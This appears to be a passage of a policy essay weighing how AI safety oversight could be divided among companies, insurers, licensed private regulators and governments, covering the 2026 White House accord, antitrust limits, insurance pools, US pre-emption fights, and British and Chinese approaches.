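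King and Lenox concluded that industry self-regulation programmes may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who can find out what members do and have no stake in protecting them. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King adds that effective programmes often rely on campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members.

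### What AI companies have agreed

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes guidance on topics such as testing for dangerous abilities. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats to those models and worrying new abilities. This kind of cooperation is easier because every member gains from the warnings. The Forum has not announced anything like INPO's inspections or grades, or a penalty for members that keep a problem to themselves.

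The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is broader. President Trump, who prefers the name "super intelligence" for AI, published it on 29 September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Forum but did not sign, and the accord does not bind Chinese developers.

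The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
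| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly which technical safety controls it will introduce, and when |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum company standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance |

All of these commitments are voluntary, and the board meeting is only a target. A company can meet the audit deadline by signing a contract, because the accord sets no date for finishing the audit. The headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* suggests that the commitments have moral rather than legal force.

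| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | INPO's staff and people from other operators | The company itself | An auditor that the company hires |
| Who sees the result | Every operator's chief executive, and the regulator if there are serious problems | The trade association | The published deadlines don't say |
| What a poor performer risks | Embarrassment, higher premiums and a shutdown | Expulsion, though it had never happened | Bad publicity |

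The accord is therefore closer to Responsible Care than to INPO. Its one advantage over the chemical programme is that the government helped set the deadlines and can ask publicly whether each company met them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding. If companies expect that to happen, they have more reason to comply now.

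A voluntary promise can also take the place of a law. The Deepwater Horizon commission describes how American electricity companies opposed rules on toxic coal ash and offered a voluntary plan. The Environmental Protection Agency stepped back from regulating the ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash waste.

### The antitrust obstacle

AI companies that wanted to copy INPO would have to be careful about punishing one another, because the penalties that would make a joint rule work can also make it illegal. American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. In 1941, for example, the Supreme Court ruled against a group of dress designers who jointly refused to supply shops that sold copied designs. King and Lenox cite antitrust rules as one reason the chemical association had so little control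 over its members.

An agreement to slow down is even riskier. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. According to Huamani, they argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make a subscription worth less.

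The plaintiffs' main evidence is from 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs also cite the employees' statement from July. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to what they call the "shortcut" of private collective restraint.

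The plaintiffs will have to prove there was an agreement, and a court may decide that the four leaders only expressed similar opinions in public. Even if the plaintiffs prove an agreement, a safety motive might not be enough to defend it. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable, and it could object to a pact to delay new models for the same reason. Companies face much less legal risk when they share information about security flaws or testing methods, as long as each still decides for itself what to release and when.

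### For and against an exemption

Amodei's essay asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) makes a related case for a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. Successful antitrust plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, so a cautious lawyer might advise against a meeting even if a court would probably allow it. Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

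Opponents suspect the companies' motives. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law, because they could use the exemption to stifle competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Law360 reports that the Trump administration has described it as "moat-digging", which suggests that the leading companies want to keep others out (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and is a vice-chair of the AI task force, doubts that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption are sincere (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

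Others think the companies can do a lot without an antitrust exemption. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one to begin. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already offers several routes, with different degrees of protection and oversight. Regulators could also issue clearer guidance, an option that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) weighs against relying on the law as it stands.

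Guidance would help less than it seems to, because it can't stop private lawsuits. The Justice Department will tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, but its answer would not have bound the four subscribers who sued in September. Only Congress could give the companies reliable protection from such lawsuits.

The case for an exemption is strongest for exchanging information about flaws, incidents and safety tests, because this does little harm to customers. It is much weaker for a joint slowdown, because the market leaders would decide how much competition they face, and outsiders would struggle to tell caution from self-interest. The government could avoid this problem by setting a common limit by law, so that companies would not need a private agreement.

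### Insurers as private regulators

Insurers can penalise a careless company without any agreement among its rivals. They can inspect the company before offering cover, require safeguards, charge more if it looks risky, or refuse to insure it. When ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, many cyber insurers began to require customers to protect their accounts with more than a password.

This works only if companies need the cover, for instance because a law or a large customer demands it. Insurers also compete, and they can win business by asking fewer questions. Competition weakened marine insurers in this way during the shipping slump of the 1980s.

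The market for AI insurance is small but growing. Munich Re, a large German insurer, has covered the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay out when an AI tool performs much worse than it did in its initial tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines a safety standard with audits and insurance, so a customer that fails the audit has an immediate reason to fix the problem. These products mostly suit businesses that use AI, and cover fairly ordinary losses, such as those caused by a chatbot giving customers wrong information.

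Other insurers are moving away from covering AI. An older policy that doesn't mention AI may cover it by accident, and insurers dislike risks they haven't priced. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for claims that arise from almost any use of AI. Exclusions protect insurers but also remove their reason to check how carefully customers use AI.

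### Why the largest losses are hard to insure

Insurance works best when many customers face separate risks. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, and their losses are unrelated. An insurer covering all of them can expect about ten claims a year, and the number would exceed 20 in fewer than one year in 500. It could safely operate with $20 million in premiums and reserves.

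Now suppose all 1,000 use the same AI model, and a single fault would cause every loss at once. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The same $20 million would cover only 2% of the claims.

A catastrophe caused by a frontier model would be harder still to insure, because insurers have no past losses to help them estimate its likelihood or cost. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. By comparison, California's SB 53 counts more than $1 billion of property damage in one incident as a catastrophe. A developer also has little financial reason to insure against losses that would bankrupt it, because it can't pay out more than it owns.

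The nuclear industry deals with this through a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act. The operator of each large reactor site buys $500 million of private liability cover. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute to a shared pool, which raises the total to roughly $16 billion. The law limits the industry's liability to about that amount, and Congress would decide how to handle further losses.

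A similar pool for AI would make each developer pay for the others' accidents, which would give them a financial reason to inspect one another. But a liability cap like the nuclear one would leave victims or taxpayers to bear losses above the cap, and might make developers less careful. Congress would probably have to make membership compulsory, since a developer could otherwise avoid paying for its rivals' accidents by staying out.

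## How much can government leave to companies and private auditors?

Under a compulsory insurance pool, Congress would require developers to join and then rely on them to inspect one another. Other proposals give government a much smaller or much larger role. Some people would begin with voluntary promises. Others want government to check company-designed controls, license private regulators, or test and license models itself.

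### Voluntary commitments first

The best argument for beginning with voluntary promises is that nobody yet knows what the rules should be. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said in October 2023 that the country would not rush to regulate AI, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't fully understand. Three months earlier, President Biden had obtained voluntary commitments from seven AI companies while his administration worked on an executive order. Companies can agree on a promise in weeks and revise it if it proves misguided, and legislatures can later write the ones that work into law. Safety frameworks, for example, were a voluntary pledge in 2024 and became a legal duty in California in 2026.

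The newest promises are the ten Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that promotes transatlantic dialogue, published them on 4 December 2026 with the backing of King Charles III. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) explains that the principles carry no penalties and don't prescribe a system of regulation. Some of the world's most powerful AI companies have signed them, so critics could later cite the principles against those companies.

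The main objection is that companies have little reason to keep a promise once it becomes expensive. The chemical industry's voluntary programme expelled no one in its first decade, and its members improved no faster than other companies. Supporters can rightly reply that companies also fear bad publicity and future laws, but companies only fear a law while they think one might pass. A government that says it prefers voluntary commitments therefore makes those commitments less likely to work.

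### Trust but verify

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom commissioned a group of academics to advise California. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), based its principles on "trust but verify". Under this approach, companies design their own controls and disclose the evidence for them, and government checks what they say.

Ziosi and colleagues give the fullest defence of the idea in their November 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. They begin with what they call an *evidence dilemma*. If lawmakers act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for better rules. Companies have most of the expertise, so for now the law lets them choose their own methods.

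Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as only the beginning. They want California to build up the field of outside testing, make sure government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One writer has since moved to Anthropic, another to the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser to OpenAI. These moves are a reminder of how few people governments and companies have to choose from, though they don't undermine the argument.

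A government that relies on companies for evidence may not get what it needs. A developer that never looks for a danger can file an honest report that doesn't mention it. The reporting rules in California's SB 53 also missed the Hugging Face attack. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the law is hard to update. ARI wants federal agencies to have the power to set and enforce formal standards, including minimum safety measures. It prefers the version of New York's bill that legislators first passed, which barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. New York later aligned its law with California's, which has no such ban.

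Supporters of "trust but verify" can accept most of this, because broader incident reports and compulsory audits are both forms of verification. Their position is persuasive as a plan for learning. But California has so far relied much more on trust than on verification. It requires no outside audit, and its officials don't routinely inspect what developers do.

### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed *regulatory markets* in papers published in 2019 and 2023. The scheme would work like this:

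1. The government sets a goal, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they are able to meet the goal.
3. Every company must hire a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The private regulator writes detailed rules for its clients and enforces them.
5. The government checks the results, and fines a regulator or takes away its licence if its clients fall short.

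These regulators would do more than auditors, who check a company against rules that somebody else wrote. They would have a reason to invent better methods, since a cheaper method that achieved the same safety would win them clients. They could pay enough to hire people who would otherwise work for AI companies. Elected governments would still decide how much risk is acceptable.

Fathom, an American nonprofit, promotes a related scheme based on *independent verification organisations*, private bodies that a state would license to check AI developers. It supported California's SB 813, described earlier. The bill made certification voluntary, and an early version gave certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. This would have given companies a strong reason to take part, but it could also have left injured people without compensation when a certifier made a mistake.

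Private regulators may compete to be lenient. Banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the banks' own products, and the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent such leniency by judging private regulators on results. That should work for harms that happen often. If one regulator's clients sell chatbots that leak customer data three times as often as everyone else's, officials will soon notice.

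Disasters are too rare for accident records to reliably distinguish strict regulators from lenient ones. Suppose a strict regulator and a lenient one each oversee five AI developers. Each client of the strict regulator has a 1% chance of a serious accident in any year, and each client of the lenient one has a 3% chance. Over ten years, each regulator oversees 50 company-years of development (5 × 10).

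| | Strict regulator | Lenient regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no serious accident in ten years | 0.99^50 ≈ 61% | 0.97^50 ≈ 22% |
| Chance of at least one | 39% | 78% |

The lenient regulator has about a one in five chance of a perfect record after a decade, and the strict one will quite often have had an accident. A government that took away licences on this evidence would regularly punish the wrong regulator. It could use near misses and staged attacks instead, which produce more data, but then it would need officials who can judge AI safety work, a need the scheme was supposed to reduce. The measurements are also hard to get right. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest, but calls it "notoriously difficult" to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

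### A public authority

Sam Altman told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that he favoured creating an agency to license AI models above a certain level of ability. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy before release, or pay fines of at least $1 million a day.

Senate leaders have since discussed something similar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on a draft that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks, which had not settled how much power the government would have. The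 main dispute was over who should run the tests. Klobuchar insists that developers work with government experts to verify and test models.

Unlike a private auditor, a public authority doesn't depend on developers for business. It can force a company to hand over evidence and use classified information about biological and nuclear weapons that private auditors aren't allowed to see. Voters can also hold it accountable through the politicians who oversee it.

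Critics doubt that governments have the speed or expertise to assess new AI models. A licensing agency that took a year to examine a model would finish after the developer had replaced it, and officials under pressure might approve everything or refuse anything new. Britain's AI Security Institute examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, which shows that a government can hire people able to test the newest models. But the institute has no legal powers and depends on developers' cooperation. California's attorney general has legal powers but is still hiring experts.

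Regulators could pay for more staff by charging companies fees. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies for reviewing their products, and approval times fell sharply over the following decade as the agency hired more reviewers. Critics have worried ever since that an agency partly funded by the industry will try to please it.

The power to block a model can also be abused. A government could use it to punish a company whose chatbot criticised the president, or to protect a favoured company from a new competitor. The right to go to court in the Senate draft offers some protection, but a delay of several months could cause most of the harm before a judge ruled.

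### What a public inspection can add

The evidence on workplace inspections, one form of direct government oversight, is unusually good because California's workplace safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. In 2012, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson used this random selection as an experiment in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*.

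They matched each of 409 workplaces that the agency had picked at random to inspect between 1996 and 2006 with a similar one in the same industry and region that the agency could have picked but didn't. They counted injuries using claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for injuries at work. Employers' own injury logs would have been less reliable, because an inspection may lead an employer to record injuries more fully, which makes its workplace look more dangerous.

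Injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% compared with the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The reductions lasted for at least four years after the inspection. Levine and colleagues estimated that an inspection saved about $355,000 in medical costs and lost earnings. They found no sign that inspected companies lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close. With about 400 workplaces in each group, the sizes of these effects are uncertain, and the study could have missed a small loss of jobs.

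The certification study by Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel found a larger reduction in injuries, about 20%. But the certified companies had volunteered, while government inspectors also visited companies that would never have volunteered, so the larger reduction doesn't show that private certificates work better than public inspections.

Workplace inspectors look for familiar hazards they know how to fix, such as missing guards on machines. An inspector at an AI developer would often be looking for problems nobody has seen before. The result is most relevant to simple precautions, such as whether a monitor is running or whether an agent's test environment has an open route to the internet. Several of OpenAI's July failures involved simple precautions like these.

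A regulator could run a similar experiment on AI developers. There are only a handful of them, so it would need to choose projects at random within each company. If a developer ran 300 risky tests a year, officials could inspect a random 60 and compare near misses in those with near misses in the other 240. Staff would probably apply what they learned from an inspection to their other tests, so the comparison would tend to underestimate the benefit of inspections.

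### Four questions for each task

None of the four positions is equally convincing for every task. It helps to ask the same questions about each one.

| Task | Who has the information? | Who gains from a lenient answer? | Who can compel? | Who bears the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting acceptable risk | Developers know the technology, and the public knows what it will accept | Developers and their investors | Legislatures | Mostly people outside the company |
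| Testing | Developers, though governments know more about weapons | Developers, and auditors who want to be hired again | A regulator, or an auditor with a legal right of access | Users, and people who never chose to use AI |
| Investigating failures | The developer, its staff and the victim | Managers who ignored a warning, and sometimes officials who missed it | Courts, prosecutors, or an investigator with subpoena power | Past victims, and future ones if nobody learns from the failure |
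| Stopping a release | The developer, usually long before anyone else | The developer, and customers waiting for the model | The developer's managers, or a government with the power to block | The public if the model is dangerous, or the developer and its customers if it isn't |

Companies have the weakest claim to set the acceptable level of risk. Their knowledge helps them estimate the chance that a model will help someone make a weapon, but it gives them no special right to decide how much of that risk other people should accept. Yet under SB 53 each developer sets its own thresholds. A legislature could set the limit in general terms and let an agency or a private regulator turn it into technical rules.

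Testing is the task that government can most safely share. Developers have to do most of it because they need the results every day to build their models. The Gujarat experiment suggests that private auditors can check this work honestly if the companies don't choose or pay them directly. Government still needs its own testers to test for dangers that involve secret information and to repeat a sample of the auditors' work.

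An investigator must be able to demand documents and must have had no part in the failure. That rules out the developer and any auditor who had approved its controls. It may also rule out the regulator, which is why the United States separates its transport accident investigators from the agencies that write the rules. The investigators could still hire private experts.

In an emergency, the developer can stop a release or a test much faster than any official. But the developer also loses the most money by stopping, so a government needs the power to stop both releases and internal tests when the developer won't. The government should have to give its reasons quickly and defend them in court.

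### Washington or the states?

People in the United States also disagree about whether the federal government or the states should do all this. *Pre-emption* means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describe most of the recent attempts to pre-empt state AI laws.

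| Date | Attempt | What it would do to state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | President Trump's Executive Order 14365 | Sets up a team of federal lawyers to challenge them, and withholds some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones |
| March 2026 | White House legislative framework | Asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
| June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act | Overrides state laws on developing models for three years |
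| July 2026 | Proposed FTC policy statement | Argues that existing federal rules already override state laws that conflict with them |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, a House bill | Bans new state duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | Overrides state laws, in terms that the negotiators had not published |
| November 2026 | Representative Lori Trahan's proposal | Keeps state laws that protect people more than the federal one |

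None of these is a statute yet. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to erase state laws. Lawyers acting under the executive order can ask a court to strike down a state law, but they would need to show that it conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. Pressure can still work without a ruling. In May, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law before any court had decided the cases that xAI and the Justice Department had brought over it. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that other states were increasingly passing AI laws despite Trump's warning.

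Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants to replace differing state rules with one national standard, which he says would give developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A federal agency would also have better access than any state to intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers.

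The patchwork argument is weaker for frontier models than for other AI. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the California, New York and Illinois laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement. OpenAI supports using them as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Michigan and Massachusetts have their own bills, so the patchwork could grow. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of consensus among the state bills on requiring companies to publish and follow safety frameworks.

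Opponents fear that Congress will replace strong protections with weak ones. Sacha Haworth, of the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the same draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thinks its pre-emption of state law is so broad that the draft would do more harm than good as written.

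Pre-emption could also stop states from trying different rules. Supporters of audits failed to get them into California's or New York's law, but succeeded in Illinois. A three-year ban on state audit rules starting in 2027 would cancel at least the first two rounds of Illinois audits. Congress could require its own audits instead, as the FRONTIER Act does, but then nobody could compare the two approaches.

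Trahan's version, known as *floor pre-emption*, would keep stricter state laws and override weaker ones. It seems the best compromise, though somebody would have to decide which laws are stricter. For example, if a state required a short report within 72 hours and Congress required a full one within ten days, it isn't obvious which would protect people more. Trahan's party, the Democrats, will control the House from January, so this version has a better chance there than it did in the summer.

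### Britain puts an international agreement first

Britain has the expert testers but no general AI law, and its government is not rushing to pass one. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that countries should agree on common principles before Britain legislates further, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He wants the G20, a group of large economies, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in November 2027.

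The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out what the compact would cover. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts must be able to check how they manage those risks. Governments should also steer AI towards uses such as science and medicine. The AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and has offered to help other countries test models.

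There is a reasonable case for this order. A dangerous model can harm people in Britain wherever its developer is based, and the largest developers could delay launching their products in Britain if its rules were strict. But the summit is a year away, and Burnham accepts that governments may have to introduce safeguards sooner. Even a G20 agreement would need national laws to bind companies, so it would be useful for Britain to start writing its law now.

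Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September for a comprehensive AI law with stronger independent oversight. The government replied on 20 November, stressing the role of existing regulators, such as those for data protection and medicines. It has set no timetable for a bill. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government that was struggling to agree on which risks to address and how far the rules should go. In September, the government had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to stay under human control (Wingate, 2026, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*).

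### China's filing system

For products the public can use, China leaves the least to companies. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to assess the service's security and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice, officials examine the model before it launches. National standards set out what companies should test. One requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions that it should not answer under the standard.

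China's filing system shows that a government can review hundreds of AI services without stopping the industry from growing quickly. But its main purpose is to control what chatbots say, including about politics. A test made of questions is a poor way to find out whether an agent will break into another company's computers. The filing duty also excludes systems that a company uses only for its own research, so a Chinese developer running OpenAI's July tests would not have had to file the research model first.

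China has no single national AI law. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, said that it would speed up work on a comprehensive one and set safety standards for every stage of a system's life, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) reported in August that the country had already written nearly 200 such standards. Standards that cover a system's whole life could extend oversight to training and internal testing, where the filing system is weakest. They would not by themselves create an independent check, because a government that writes the standards, reviews the models and also promotes the industry can gain from judging models leniently.
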